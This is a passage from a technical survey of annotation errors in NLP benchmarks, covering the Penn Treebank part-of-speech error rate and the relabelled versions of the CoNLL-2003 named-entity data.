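Plain held-out prediction, the simplest model-based method, did best overall. Among the methods that rank labels instead of flagging them, sorting by the probability of the gold label and combining several rankings both did well. Klie and colleagues still recommend variation n-grams for repetitive text, because the labels this method flags are usually wrong.

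The scores on sentiment are low because most of the flags are the model's own mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, and the model misclassifies 15% of the sentences. The program correctly flags the wrong labels on which the model is right, 0.05 × 0.85, or about 4% of the data. It also flags the correct labels on which the model is wrong, 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%. Precision is then 23%, recall 85% and F1 0.36, close to the figures in the table. A better model produces fewer false flags, which is why it helps when the errors are random.

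Real errors are harder to find. Klie and colleagues examined 293 corrected labels in CoNLL-2003, and fewer than four of the 16 applicable methods found each of 165 of these errors. About three-quarters of the 165 were inconsistencies, mostly sports teams labeled LOC in some places and ORG in others. Methods that compare the labels given to the same word found 63% of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty, while held-out prediction found 31%. Klie and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

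The CoNLL-2003 results need some caution because the "known" errors are those that Reiss and colleagues had found. A method loses precision when it flags a real error they missed. The Reiss-style ensemble found 65% of the clear mistakes in the hardest group, and no other method found more than 17%. At least part of that lead is probably because a similar ensemble had selected the errors.

### From flagged errors to an error rate

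If people check only the flagged labels, the number of errors they confirm is a lower bound on the number in the dataset. Reiss and colleagues found 470 errors that their ensembles had not flagged, because reviewers noticed them while reading nearby text. They also stopped reviewing each list while up to a fifth of the labels they were checking were still wrong. Errors that a model has learned to reproduce are never flagged. The bound holds only if the checkers are right, since false corrections inflate the count.

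A random sample gives an estimate of the true rate. Experts check *n* labels chosen at random, whether or not a program flagged them, and find that a share *p* is wrong. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the whole dataset is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 30 of 1,000 sampled tokens have wrong tags, the estimate is 3.0%, with an interval from 1.9% to 4.1%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tokens. The formula assumes the experts draw tokens one by one. If they check whole articles, the interval should usually be wider, because errors tend to cluster.

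Sampling also shows how many errors a detection method misses. Klie and colleagues suggest having experts carefully annotate part of the data and using it to estimate recall, and Chong and colleagues likewise recommend sampling to estimate the total number of errors. Checking all the flagged labels and a random sample of the rest is often efficient. Suppose a program flags 500 of 10,000 labels, and 150 of these are wrong. Experts then check 2,000 of the 9,500 unflagged labels and find 20 errors, or 1%. That implies about 95 errors among the unflagged labels and 245 in total, or about 2.5% of all labels, compared with 1.5% if only the flagged errors are counted. The interval for the unflagged labels runs from about 54 to 136 errors, which puts the overall error rate between 2.0% and 2.9%.

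## Part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank

People who write about part-of-speech tagging often say that about 3% of the tags in the Penn Treebank are wrong. The figure comes from the paper that introduced the corpus, in which Marcus and colleagues estimate the error rate of the whole corpus at approximately 3% but do not explain how they reached that estimate. A README file from an early release gives the same estimate.

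Subtracting 3% from 100% gives 97%, which people quote as the accuracy of a human annotator or as the highest score a tagger can be expected to reach. Good taggers also score about 97% on the treebank, as reflected in the title of Christopher Manning's paper *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*. These matching figures do not by themselves show that taggers are now as good as people and that their remaining errors are noise in the labels. That conclusion also requires the 3% to hold for the text on which researchers score taggers, and to consist of errors that a tagger would not learn.

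Researchers score taggers on Wall Street Journal articles, which total about 1.17 million tokens in the standard version, but the 3% figure covers all 4.9 million tokens the project had tagged by November 1992. These also included scientific abstracts, computer manuals, farming bulletins and a retagged copy of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American writing in many genres.

Two annotators each corrected the tags in the farming bulletins and a set of literary passages, and the project then settled the differences between the two versions. Marcus and colleagues estimate an error rate well under 1% for these texts, which make up less than 4% of the corpus. The Wall Street Journal articles had only a single round of correction, in the winter and spring of 1990, according to *Inventory and Descriptions*, a guide from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the corpus.

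Marcus and colleagues planned to reduce the error rate of the whole corpus to about 1% by retraining their automatic tagger on all the corrected text, running it over the same text and having people settle every difference. Because the tagger would have trained on the labels it was checking, this plan would probably have missed many mistakes. It seems not to have been carried out for the Wall Street Journal tags. The Penn Treebank Project states in its notes to the second release that annotators had not gone through these files again, and that it had fixed technical bugs and corrected "a few tags". Taylor, Marcus and Santorini recall in *The Penn Treebank* that users of the first release had asked for more consistency and richer annotation. The second phase introduced a new scheme for sentence structure, so for the next two decades researchers scored taggers on tags that were largely unchanged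 since 1990.

### Four annotators and eight samples

Most of the human error rates quoted for the treebank come from an experiment that Marcus and colleagues ran at the start of the project. They wanted to know whether annotators should tag text by hand or correct a tagger's output. The four annotators had graduate training in linguistics, and practised correcting for 15 hours and hand tagging for six. The test material was eight 2,000-word samples from the Brown Corpus, half of them fiction. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand, then corrected four that PARTS, a tagger from AT&T Bell Labs, had already tagged.

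To measure accuracy, Marcus and colleagues made a carefully checked version of the samples by converting the existing Brown Corpus tags to Penn Treebank tags and correcting the result by hand.

| | Tagging by hand | Correcting PARTS | Correcting PARTS, one text left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes | – |
| Words on which two annotators disagreed | 7.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
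| Words on which an annotator differed from the checked version | 5.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The text left out in the last column contained many copies of a placeholder symbol for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines did not cover this symbol, and each annotator chose a part of speech for it independently. This gap, in one text out of eight, raised the disagreement rate by more than half a percentage point.

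The design favoured correction. The annotators had more training in correcting, and they corrected after they had tagged 8,000 words by hand. PARTS had also learned from the original Brown Corpus tags, which were the starting point for the checked version. If PARTS reproduced a wrong tag from the Brown Corpus, an annotator who left it alone would be counted as correct unless the people who made the checked version had noticed the mistake.

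The two error measures together give a rough estimate of how many mistakes the annotators shared. If two annotators each differ from the checked version on 5.4% of words, and never on the same word, they disagree with each other on 10.8%. The actual figure for hand tagging was 3.6 points lower, at 7.2%. Each word on which both make the same mistake removes two disagreements, so they shared mistakes on about 1.8% of words. The same calculation for corrected text, excluding the text that contained the formulas, gives about 1.7%. Correction therefore roughly halved each annotator's unshared mistakes, from 3.6% of words to about 1.8%, and left the shared ones almost unchanged. Some of the apparent shared mistakes may be faults in the checked version. Others could come from a common misreading of the guidelines or, in the corrected texts, from a wrong tag that both annotators accepted.

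The annotators left a large share of the tagger's errors uncorrected. The raw output of PARTS, the tagger, differed from the checked version on 9.6% of words. Marcus and colleagues write that the annotators reduced this by about 4.2 points, but they subtract 5.4%, their figure for hand tagging. Subtracting 4.0%, their figure for corrected text, gives a reduction of 5.6 points. With either figure, the corrected text had at least 40% as many differences as the tagger's output, including any the annotators introduced.

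For text that PARTS tagged for the treebank, Marcus and colleagues give an error rate of 7–9% before correction. About half of that came from converting the tags, because PARTS did not make some distinctions that the treebank needs, such as between the preposition in "run up a hill" and the particle in "run up a bill". If annotators removed the same proportion of errors as in the experiment, between 2.9% and 3.8% of the tags would still be wrong. The estimate of 3% is therefore reasonable for text that someone has corrected once, at least by the standards of the experiment.

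However, none of the eight samples came from the Wall Street Journal. Half were fiction, whereas the newspaper is full of company names, prices and compounds such as "stock-index futures", which pose their own difficulties. The annotators were also beginners and followed the conventions of the time. The error rate in the newspaper text could therefore be higher or lower than 3.4%.

### One hundred tagger errors

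In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning (2011), one of the developers of the Stanford tagger, took 100 of the tagger's measured errors on Wall Street Journal text and judged the reason for each. Some of the shares below include half points, apparently because some cases were split between two classes.

| Reason for the difference | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The word never had this tag in the training data | 4.5% | *slash* as a noun, when the tagger had seen it only as a verb |
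| The word was not in the training data | 4.5% | – |
| The tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16.0% | *overnight* as an adverb in "players overnight in Tokyo" |
| The right tag depends on difficult linguistic analysis | 19.5% | *set* in "They set up absurd situations", which could be present or past |
| The right tag is underspecified or unclear | 12.0% | *discontinued* in "discontinued operations", as adjective or participle |
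| The gold labels are inconsistent, or there is no standard | 28.0% | *'30s* as a number or a plural noun |
| The gold label is wrong | 15.5% | *hit* in "got hit", tagged as a base form |

The tagger was at fault in the first four classes, which make up 44.5% of the cases. The gold label was plainly wrong in 15.5%, and in another 28% the treebank had no consistent practice for the tagger to follow. A separate class covers unclear cases, where even an annotator who knows the guidelines well may have no way to choose a tag.

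The tagger's measured error was about 2.7% of tokens, so these shares translate into error rates for the corpus:

- Plainly wrong gold labels: 0.155 × 2.7% ≈ 0.4% of tokens
- Wrong or inconsistent gold labels: (0.155 + 0.28) × 2.7% ≈ 1.2% of tokens

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the tagger and the treebank would differ on about 27. About four of those would be clear mistakes in the treebank, and about eight more would be cases without a consistent standard. The four are label errors in the strict sense that they break the guidelines, and some of the inconsistent tags may break them too.

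The sample of 100 is small, so the estimates are imprecise. The usual 95% interval for wrong labels is about 8% to 23% of the tagger's measured errors, or 0.2% to 0.6% of all tokens. For wrong and inconsistent labels together, it is 0.9% to 1.4% of all tokens. These intervals account only for sampling error. One linguist made the judgements, and another might distinguish "wrong" from "inconsistent" labels differently.

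Dickinson (2006), in *An Investigation into Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging*, also examined a tagger's disagreements with the gold labels by hand and concluded that label errors have a "profound effect" on reported accuracy. The share of plainly wrong labels Manning found is close to the 18% Blaheta found for function tags, a different task.

### Mistakes, conventions and open cases

Annotators often make clear mistakes with past-tense verbs and past participles, because most English verbs use the same form for both. In "our market got hit", *hit* can only be a participle. *Joined* is a participle after *has* but a past-tense verb in "she joined the board". An annotator can nearly always find the right tag by looking at a few words around the verb, but the deciding word may be some distance away, and someone correcting thousands of tags an hour may not look for it.

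*That* is harder to tag, though it too usually has a correct tag. In "the claim that the company failed", *that* introduces a complete clause and is tagged IN, the tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. In "the claim that the company denied", it is a relative pronoun standing for the thing denied, and is tagged WDT. The two phrases differ only in the verb, which determines the correct tag. Because the treebank also records sentence structure, a program can often work out the correct tag by rule, which is how Manning repaired some of these errors before retraining a tagger.

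Other tags are right or wrong only by a convention in the guidelines. The tagging guidelines of the Penn Treebank Project require annotators to tag hyphenated modifiers before a noun as adjectives. This rule makes *stock-index* an adjective in "stock-index futures", although a linguist could defend calling it a noun. Annotators followed the rule for 8,605 hyphenated words in the Wall Street Journal text. Another 2,466 hyphenated words before nouns have noun tags, and most of these break the rule. In "stock-index futures", *stock-index* is tagged as an adjective 41 times and as a noun 36 times. Those 36 noun tags are errors under the definition of a label error used here, even though they would not mislead anyone about the meaning of the sentence.

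The guidelines do not make clear whether *Brothers* in "Salomon Brothers", the name of an investment bank, is a singular or plural proper noun. The word has a plural ending, but the whole name refers to one company. Annotators tagged it as singular 42 times and as plural 30 times. They tagged *Motors* in "General Motors" as plural 51 times and as singular 35 times. The same word in the same name should have the same tag, so these tags are inconsistent, but the guidelines do not show which ones to change. The variation n-gram search found 140 inconsistent words or phrases of this sort, most of them involving singular and plural proper nouns.

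Grammarians have classified *worth* in "worth a million dollars" sometimes as a preposition and sometimes as an adjective. It takes an object, as a preposition does, but it also describes a noun after *is*, as an adjective does. Annotators cannot settle the question by reading more carefully, so a corpus needs a convention that gives the word the same tag everywhere.

Marcus and colleagues allowed annotators to give a word more than one tag when its part of speech could not be decided or when the annotator was unsure. In practice, annotators used a few recurring pairs, such as adjective or past participle, noun or gerund, and adverb or particle. The first pair suits words like *discontinued* in "discontinued operations". Double tags do not make the corpus consistent, because one annotator may use two tags where another confidently picks one. Readers also cannot tell from a double tag whether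 the word is ambiguous or the annotator was unsure.

### Why 3%, 1.2% and 0.4% can all be right

The search for repeated text with different tags led to 4,417 tag corrections in the Wall Street Journal portion, or about 0.4% of its 1.17 million tokens. The share of plainly wrong labels implied by Manning's sample is also about 0.4%, but the two figures count different things and may include few of the same errors.

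| Rate | Text | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | The whole corpus as of 1992 | All wrong tags, as Marcus and colleagues estimated them | Nothing in principle, but it has no published derivation |
| About 1.2% | Wall Street Journal | Wrong or inconsistent tags on which a tagger differed from the gold label | Errors that the tagger has learned to reproduce |
| About 0.4% | Wall Street Journal | Plainly wrong tags on which a tagger differed from the gold label | Errors that the tagger reproduces, and all inconsistencies without a clear answer |
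| About 0.4% | Wall Street Journal | Wrong tags in passages of six or more words that occur at least twice with different tags | Errors in text that is never repeated, or that recur in every copy |

The three lower figures are lower bounds, because each method can detect only some of the errors. The repeated-text figure also leaves out cases such as "Salomon Brothers", which would add between 362 and 369 corrections depending on which tag is right. Adding these, all 2,466 hyphenated nouns, and 94 mistakes from a check of words such as determiners brings the total to at most about 7,300 tokens, or 0.6%, since some of these probably overlap and not every hyphenated noun is an error.

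"Salomon Brothers" also shows how label errors can go undetected when a tagger repeats them. A tagger that has learned the more frequent tag and always labels *Brothers* as singular will differ from the gold label in the 30 cases tagged plural. If plural is the right tag, those 30 gold labels are correct and the other 42 are wrong. The tagger agrees with all 42 wrong labels, so an audit of its measured errors would miss them.

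The tagger's measured error was 2.7%. By Manning's classification, 1.2% of tokens were the tagger's own mistakes, which leaves at most 1.5% for wrong, inconsistent and unclear labels together. If 3% of the Wall Street Journal tags were wrong and the tagger reproduced none of these mistakes, label errors alone would have given it a measured error of 3%. So either the true rate in this text is below 3%, or the tagger reproduces at least half of the wrong tags.

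A tagger could reproduce that many errors only if they followed a pattern, since it cannot predict random ones. There is some reason to expect patterns, because the tags began as the output of an automatic tagger, probably PARTS given the date. A later tagger would learn any mistake that PARTS made regularly and annotators often overlooked as if it were a rule of English. The annotators in the project's early experiment also seem to have made the same mistakes as each other on nearly 2% of words. A total error rate near 3% is therefore possible, but random errors cannot account for most of it.

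Annotators could settle the question by tagging a random sample of the Wall Street Journal tokens according to the guidelines, without seeing the existing tags. If the true error rate were 3%, a sample of 5,000 tokens would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, small enough to distinguish 3% from 1.2%.

### A measured rate for British English

The British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of British English, does have a published error rate, estimated from a sample. UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University, tagged the corpus automatically and had people check 50,000 words from 26 texts by hand. The tagger output two tags when it could not choose between them, which happened for 3.75% of words. Its error rate was 1.15%, or 2.00% if users keep only the first tag of each pair.

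The published error rate is lower for the machine-tagged British corpus (2.00%) than for the treebank, which people corrected (3%), but the two numbers are hard to compare. The British tagger was about a decade newer than PARTS and used a different set of tags. Only the 2.00% comes from an actual count. If the checkers could see the tagger's answers, as is usual in such work, they may have missed some errors, and the true rate would then be higher.

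The British figures show more clearly which tags have the most errors. UCREL found no errors in many tags, such as the one for *did*, because the spelling leaves no doubt. But 15% of the words tagged as the present-tense base form of a verb were mistagged, and most of these should have been tagged as infinitives. Of the 50 words wrongly tagged as past-tense verbs, 44 were past participles. The same confusion over participles occurs in the treebank, and PARTS could not distinguish infinitives from present-tense forms at all. A corpus's average error rate can therefore badly mislead someone studying a particular kind of word.

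The error rate fell from 1.15% to 0.71% when UCREL excluded confusions within one part of speech, such as a past-tense verb tagged as a participle or a common noun tagged as a proper noun. More than a third of the errors involved distinctions that many users of a tagged corpus do not need.

### Revised versions of the treebank

Later projects revised the treebank's existing tags. OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus whose final version appeared in 2013, includes part of the Wall Street Journal text with updated annotation. For the *English News Text Treebank* (2015), the Linguistic Data Consortium revised the annotation of all 2,312 Wall Street Journal files, using both automatic and manual changes to match the rules it had adopted for newer corpora, including OntoNotes and the English Web Treebank.

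The revision changed the tokenization as well as the tags. The new version has 1,203,648 tokens, about 3% more than the old one, largely because the newer rules split most hyphenated words. *Stock-index*, for example, becomes three tokens, so the whole word no longer has to be tagged as either an adjective or a noun. Splitting these words removed a whole class of label errors without anyone having to decide which of the old tags were wrong.

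Comparing the two versions does not give an error rate for the original, since some tags changed because they were wrong and others because the rules had changed or the token no longer exists. The Consortium's description of the release does not separate these cases and gives no error rate for either version. A tagger's score on the revised text is also not comparable with the familiar 97%, which is based on the old tags and tokenization.

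Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating many languages in the same way, has only 17 broad parts of speech. Researchers use programs to convert the treebank's annotation into this scheme. Past-tense verbs and participles both become verbs, so an annotator's confusion between them disappears from the main tag. *Brothers* in "Salomon Brothers" becomes a proper noun whichever tag it had. UCREL's error rate dropped when it ignored such distinctions, which gives a rough idea of how much broader tags can help.

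Some problems remain with broad tags. Annotators still have to tag *discontinued* in "discontinued operations" as an adjective or a verb, and the two uses of *that* still have different tags. A conversion program that relies on the original tags will also copy an error into the new scheme whenever the wrong tag and the correct one belong to different broad classes.

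## Named entities in CoNLL-2003

Several teams have rechecked the names in CoNLL-2003 and published corrected versions, so researchers know much more about its label errors than about those in the Penn Treebank. Published error rates run from about 1% to about 10%, and much of the spread comes from counting different things. Wang and colleagues counted sentences in the test set, while Reiss and colleagues counted mentions in the whole corpus. Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CLEANCONLL*, counted the mentions they relabelled or added when they made CleanCoNLL. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, compared CleanCoNLL with the original token by token.

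| Rate | Unit | Part of the corpus | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.38% (186 of 3,453) | Sentence | Test set | Sentences in which Wang and colleagues corrected a label |
| 7.5% (421 of 5,648) | Mention | Test set | Labels that Reiss and colleagues judged wrong |
| 6.16% (348 of 5,648) | Mention | Test set | Labels that Reiss and colleagues judged wrong, leaving out faulty tokens and sentence boundaries |
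| 3.8% (1,320 of 35,089) | Mention | Whole corpus | Labels that Reiss and colleagues judged wrong |
| 9.4% | Mention | Test set | Labels that Rücker and Akbik changed or added |
| 7.0% (2,457 of 35,089) | Mention | Whole corpus | Labels that Rücker and Akbik changed or added |
| 10.3% (2,115 of 20,617) | Sentence | Whole corpus | Sentences in which Rücker and Akbik changed a label |
| 1.20% of 301,353 | Token | Whole corpus | Tokens whose label differs between the original and CleanCoNLL |
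| About 10% | Mention | 100 selected sentences | Original labels that Rücker and Akbik judged wrong or missing |

The changes in CleanCoNLL affect 10.3% of sentences, 7.0% of mentions and 1.2% of tokens. The sentence rate is the highest because a sentence is counted if even one of its mentions is wrong. The token rate is the lowest because most tokens are not part of a name and their labels are undisputed. The mention rate is the most useful for judging scores, since F1 on this dataset is calculated over mentions.

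The difference between Reiss and colleagues' error rate and Wang and colleagues' means little, because the first is 6.16% of mentions and the second is 5.38% of sentences. Reiss and colleagues attributed the 0.78-point difference to their reviewers reading whole documents while Wang and colleagues' annotators saw sentences in isolation. That explanation is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues let their annotators look at the surrounding paragraph. Their 5.38% is 186 sentences, and if each had one wrong mention, the rate would be 186/5,648, or 3.3% of mentions. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) report in *CoNLL#* that Wang and colleagues changed the labels of 309 tokens, so their rate can hardly be above 309/5,648, or 5.5%. The gap between the teams' rates is therefore somewhere between 0.7 and 2.9 points.

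Rücker and Akbik compared four versions of CoNLL-2003: the original, the Reiss version, CleanCoNLL and an intermediate version of their own. They drew 100 sentences from those whose labels differed between at least two versions, and judged all the labels. About 10% of mentions were wrong or missing in the original, about 7% in the Reiss version and about 1% in CleanCoNLL. The sample is useful for comparing the versions, but it overstates the original's error rate across the whole corpus because it excludes sentences with the same labels in every version, which probably have the fewest errors.

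### How the three teams worked

The 5.38% figure comes from five people who checked the whole test set, not from the CrossWeigh program. Wang and colleagues went through the guidelines with them before they saw any data, then gave each sentence to two of the five and encouraged them to look up doubtful names with a search engine. The annotators agreed 95.66% of the time. A final round of verification covered every sentence where the two annotators and the original labels did not all match.

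One line of the test set reads "Seagramd ace 20/11/96 5,000 Japan". The original MISC label covered only *Seagramd*. The annotators compared the line with others and worked out that it belonged to a table of ships loading cargo, so they extended the mention to *Seagramd ace*. This is probably a misspelling of Seagrand Ace, a real vessel.

People read every sentence, so the count is not limited to errors that a program flagged. It leaves out problems they chose not to correct, including errors in tokens and sentence boundaries and some oddities that the original annotators had repeated consistently. For example, all of *CENTRAL DIVISION*, in North American sport, is labelled MISC, but only *ENGLISH* is labelled in *ENGLISH PREMIER LEAGUE*.

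Reiss and colleagues searched the whole corpus for errors, but they read only the labels their ensembles flagged and the text nearby. The ensembles flagged few labels in the training set, so the overall error rate of 3.8% is probably a larger underestimate than the test-set rate of 7.5%. Outside the test set, they found 899 errors among 29,441 mentions, or 3.1%. Rücker and Akbik later changed or added about 6.5% of labels outside the test set, compared with 9.4% in it. The test set seems to have a higher error rate than the rest of the corpus, but by a smaller margin than in Reiss and colleagues' figures.

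Rücker and Akbik started from the Reiss corrections and added evidence from AIDA, a dataset that links names in the same news stories to Wikipedia pages. The public database Wikidata records what kind of thing each page describes. In one story, the gold label of *William Hill* was PER (person), but the name refers to a British bookmaker. A link to the company's page shows that the label should be ORG (organization). Rücker and Akbik used rules based on Wikidata's categories to assign types to 4,163 of the 5,595 Wikipedia pages in AIDA. Two annotators labeled the other 1,432 by hand and agreed on 94.9% of them.

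They then ran three rounds of held-out prediction. In the first, a model flagged 1,020 labels and the reviewers made 521 corrections. In the second, the model only chose a type for mentions already marked, which led to 709 flags and 98 corrections. In the third, the model only marked where names begin and end, and the reviewers moved boundaries in 450 of the 726 sentences it flagged.

The two annotators agreed on only 79.3% of the labels flagged in the first round, so many of these were hard to judge. One person did most of the later checking. Rücker and Akbik did the manual work themselves and acknowledge that this may have favoured changing a label over keeping it in doubtful cases.

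Their 7.0% combines 1,832 mentions with a new type (5.2%) and 625 mentions that previously had no label or had different boundaries (1.8%). It excludes another 690 mentions (2.0%) that they could not match to the original because sentence boundaries had moved.

### Types of error

Reiss and colleagues sorted the errors by what someone would have to repair.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
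| Tag | The boundaries are right but the type is wrong | *Antwerp*, the city, as ORG |
| Span | The type is right but the boundaries are wrong | *Ingeborg Helen* as PER, without the skier's surname, *Markein* |
| Both | The type and the boundaries are wrong | Only *ARAB* labelled, as MISC, in the name of the Egyptian football club *ARAB CONTRACTORS* |
| Wrong | The text is not a name | *Wednesday* as ORG in "next Wednesday" |
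| Sentence | A sentence boundary is in the wrong place | *Berlin* and *Grand Prix* as two MISC mentions, split between two sentences |
| Token | The text has not been divided properly into words | *trip-Canada* as a single MISC token, instead of *Canada* as LOC |

Their charts also have a category for missing labels. Rücker and Akbik give an example that remains uncorrected in the Reiss version. In "the cities of Manaus, Sao Paulo and Rio de Janeiro", the second and third cities have the label LOC, but *Manaus* has no label.

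Tag errors made up 48% of the total. Sentence errors accounted for 26% of errors in the training set, but 8% in the development set and 10% in the test set.

Most of the sentence and token errors came from the automatic tools used to divide the text, not from the annotators. The file format does not allow a mention to cross a sentence boundary, so nobody could have labelled *Berlin Grand Prix* correctly once the tool had split it. These two types explain the difference between the counts of 421 and 348 errors in the test set. The lower count is better for judging the annotators' work, but the higher one is better for judging the test set, because a model that finds the whole name is marked wrong whatever caused the error.

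### National teams and other conventions

One sentence in the test set begins "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title". *Japan* here means a football team, but under the Message Understanding Conference guidelines, which CoNLL-2003 mostly follows, a country's name is labelled LOC even when it stands for a team. A city's name is labelled ORG when it stands for a local club, as in "Milan's 2-1 defeat". Either label for *Japan* is defensible, and the choice is a convention, so someone who prefers the other rule will count labels that follow the convention as errors throughout the sports articles.

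Wang and colleagues and Rueda and colleagues kept LOC for national teams. Reiss and colleagues changed the label to ORG in their version, CoNLL-CODAIT, though not everywhere. Rücker and Akbik note that *Australia* is still LOC there in "the man who kicked Australia to defeat" but ORG in a sentence about a test match. They use ORG for national teams throughout CleanCoNLL and acknowledge that LOC was not an error under the original guidelines.

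Teams that agree a label is wrong may still disagree on the right one. In the football headline about Japan and China, *CHINA* was originally labeled PER, which no guideline could justify, but Wang et al. and Reiss et al. chose different replacements.

The rule affects many labels, as the totals for each type show, because so much of the corpus is about sport. Rueda and colleagues sorted the 231 test articles by subject and found that 101 were about sport, 59 of them essentially tables of results or fixtures.

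| Type | Original | CoNLL-CODAIT | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOC | 10,645 | 10,103 | 9,399 |
| ORG | 9,323 | 9,922 | 10,492 |
| PER | 10,059 | 9,983 | 9,947 |
| MISC | 5,062 | 4,933 | 5,419 |

CleanCoNLL changed or added 2,457 labels, which left it with 1,246 fewer locations and 1,169 more organisations than the original. The number of person labels hardly changed. National teams account for only part of this shift. Rücker and Akbik also decided to label airports, hospitals and universities ORG everywhere, and they changed the home team in fixtures such as "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK" from LOC to ORG. Some of the original labels were mistakes, while others followed the old rules or settled cases that the rules left open. The 7.0% is the rate of changed labels, so the label error rate under the original guidelines is lower. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody has published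 how many labels fall into each group.

The rule for labeling adjectives strongly affects how many labels a re-annotation changes. In the original dataset, adjectives such as *Italian* and *Serbian* are MISC. Rücker and Akbik took labels from Wikipedia links, so they at first labeled *Serbian* as LOC, after the country, and *Italian* in "Italian team mate" as ORG, after the football team. With these labels, 14.9% differed from the original. They then went back to MISC for adjectives, partly to keep results comparable with earlier work, and the figure dropped to 7.0%. This drop of nearly eight points is larger than the entire error rate that Reiss and colleagues reported for the test set.

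The original annotation rules are not always clear. Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, looked for documentation of the annotation, found none and had to guess why some names had the labels they did. Other teams relied on the conference guidelines, which the annotators did not always follow. Rueda and colleagues describe these differences and regard many of the harder cases as subjective.

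### Five corrected versions that disagree

There are now five corrected versions of the English data. CoNLL++ by Wang and colleagues and CoNLL# by Rueda and colleagues cover only the test set, while CoNLL-CODAIT and CleanCoNLL cover the whole corpus. Fu and colleagues made the fifth, ReCoNLL (2020), by looking for names labeled one way in the training set and another in the test set. They corrected only 105 token labels and ten sentence boundaries in the test set.

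Rueda and colleagues counted the tokens in the test set whose labels differ between versions.

| | CoNLL++ | ReCoNLL | CoNLL-CODAIT | CoNLL# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 309 | 105 | 565 | 457 |
| CoNLL++ | – | 276 | 544 | 261 |
| ReCoNLL | | – | 599 | 360 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT | | | – | 494 |

The teams did not all find the same errors and correct them in the same way. CoNLL++ and CoNLL-CODAIT differ on 544 tokens, almost as many as the 565 on which CoNLL-CODAIT differs from the original. If the two teams had changed entirely different tokens, their versions would differ on 309 + 565 = 874 tokens. Each token that both changed to the same new label lowers this count by two, so they made the same correction on at most (874 − 544)/2 = 165 tokens, little more than half of the 309 changed in CoNLL++. The calculation is approximate because Reiss and colleagues also split some tokens.

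To make CoNLL#, Rueda and colleagues first reviewed the 276 differences between CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL. They preferred CoNLL++ in 68.95% of cases and ReCoNLL in 27.44%, and rejected both in the remaining ten cases. CoNLL++ was better on local sports teams, such as the Australian sides *Tasmania* and *Victoria*, which should be labeled ORG.

Rueda and colleagues then compared the result with CoNLL-CODAIT and adopted its label in only 4.86% of the disagreements. This low figure is weak evidence about CoNLL-CODAIT's accuracy, because they had decided to keep the original guidelines, which ruled out ORG for national teams, so that the test labels would still match the uncorrected training set. The test set also has 41 fixtures like "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", in which the original annotators labelled the home team LOC. Changing these labels only in the test set would penalise a model for what it had learned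 in training. A single graduate student with training in linguistics did the adjudication, so there is no measure of agreement with a second judge.

The teams disagreed less about how to divide the text. Rueda and colleagues accepted 60 of the 68 repairs to tokens and sentence boundaries in CoNLL-CODAIT and added 42. Many of the errors arose because the software had split headlines into two sentences. In 43 of the 59 sports articles made up of tables, the split fell somewhere between the 16th and 20th characters, which cut headlines such as "Results of National Basketball Association games on Friday" in the middle of the association's name.

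CleanCoNLL appeared while Rueda and colleagues were finishing their work on CoNLL#, and they compared the two with CoNLL-CODAIT. Most tokens have the same label in all three versions. Only CoNLL# differs from the other two on 291 tokens, only CleanCoNLL on 316, and only CoNLL-CODAIT on 180, while all three have different labels on 15. CoNLL# and CleanCoNLL therefore disagree on 291 + 316 + 15 = 622 tokens, more than the 457 on which CoNLL# differs from the uncorrected original. Someone who wants a cleaner test set has to decide which annotation conventions to accept as well as which mistakes to fix.

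The name CoNLL++ refers to two different datasets. One is Wang and colleagues' corrected version of the CoNLL-2003 test set. The other is Liu and Ritter's new test set of more recent news articles, labeled in the style of CoNLL-2003 to check whether older models still work on newer text. A published score on "CoNLL++" is hard to interpret unless the paper cites one of the two.

### When a model and a label differ

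Other researchers have checked how often a model's measured errors were due to wrong labels, as Manning did for part-of-speech tags. Stanislawek and colleagues ran five models on the test set and collected 1,101 names that at least one model got wrong. Two teams, each with a linguist and a data scientist, looked for the cause of each error. They left out errors on the MISC category because they found its definition too vague.

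Some of the causes lay in the data. In "Finance Minister Eduardo Aninat", the annotators labelled *Finance* ORG, although elsewhere they left ministry names in people's titles unlabelled. Other names were ambiguous, such as *Balkan* in "Real Madrid's Balkan strike force", which could be a place or an adjective.

Reiss and colleagues found 421 incorrect labels and report that Stanislawek and colleagues found 99. Much of the gap arises because Stanislawek and colleagues reviewed only names on which at least one fairly accurate model had differed from the gold label, and corrected a label only if every member of the team was sure.

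Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the errors that remain. By their counts, the weakest model, Stanford's, made 703 errors, and the strongest, Flair, made 370. But inconsistent labels were involved in 19 of Stanford's errors and 20 of Flair's, and badly divided words or sentences in 38 of Stanford's and 33 of Flair's. A better model can work out that *Pace* is a surname, but it can't predict that an annotator labelled *Finance* differently this time.

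Rücker and Akbik found a much larger share with a newer and stronger model, FLERT. They trained it separately on four versions of the data, sampled 100 of its measured errors on each, and judged whether the model was wrong, the label was wrong, or both answers were acceptable. On the original data, the model was right and the label wrong in 47% of the sampled errors, compared with 31% on the Reiss version and 6% to 7% on the two variants of CleanCoNLL.

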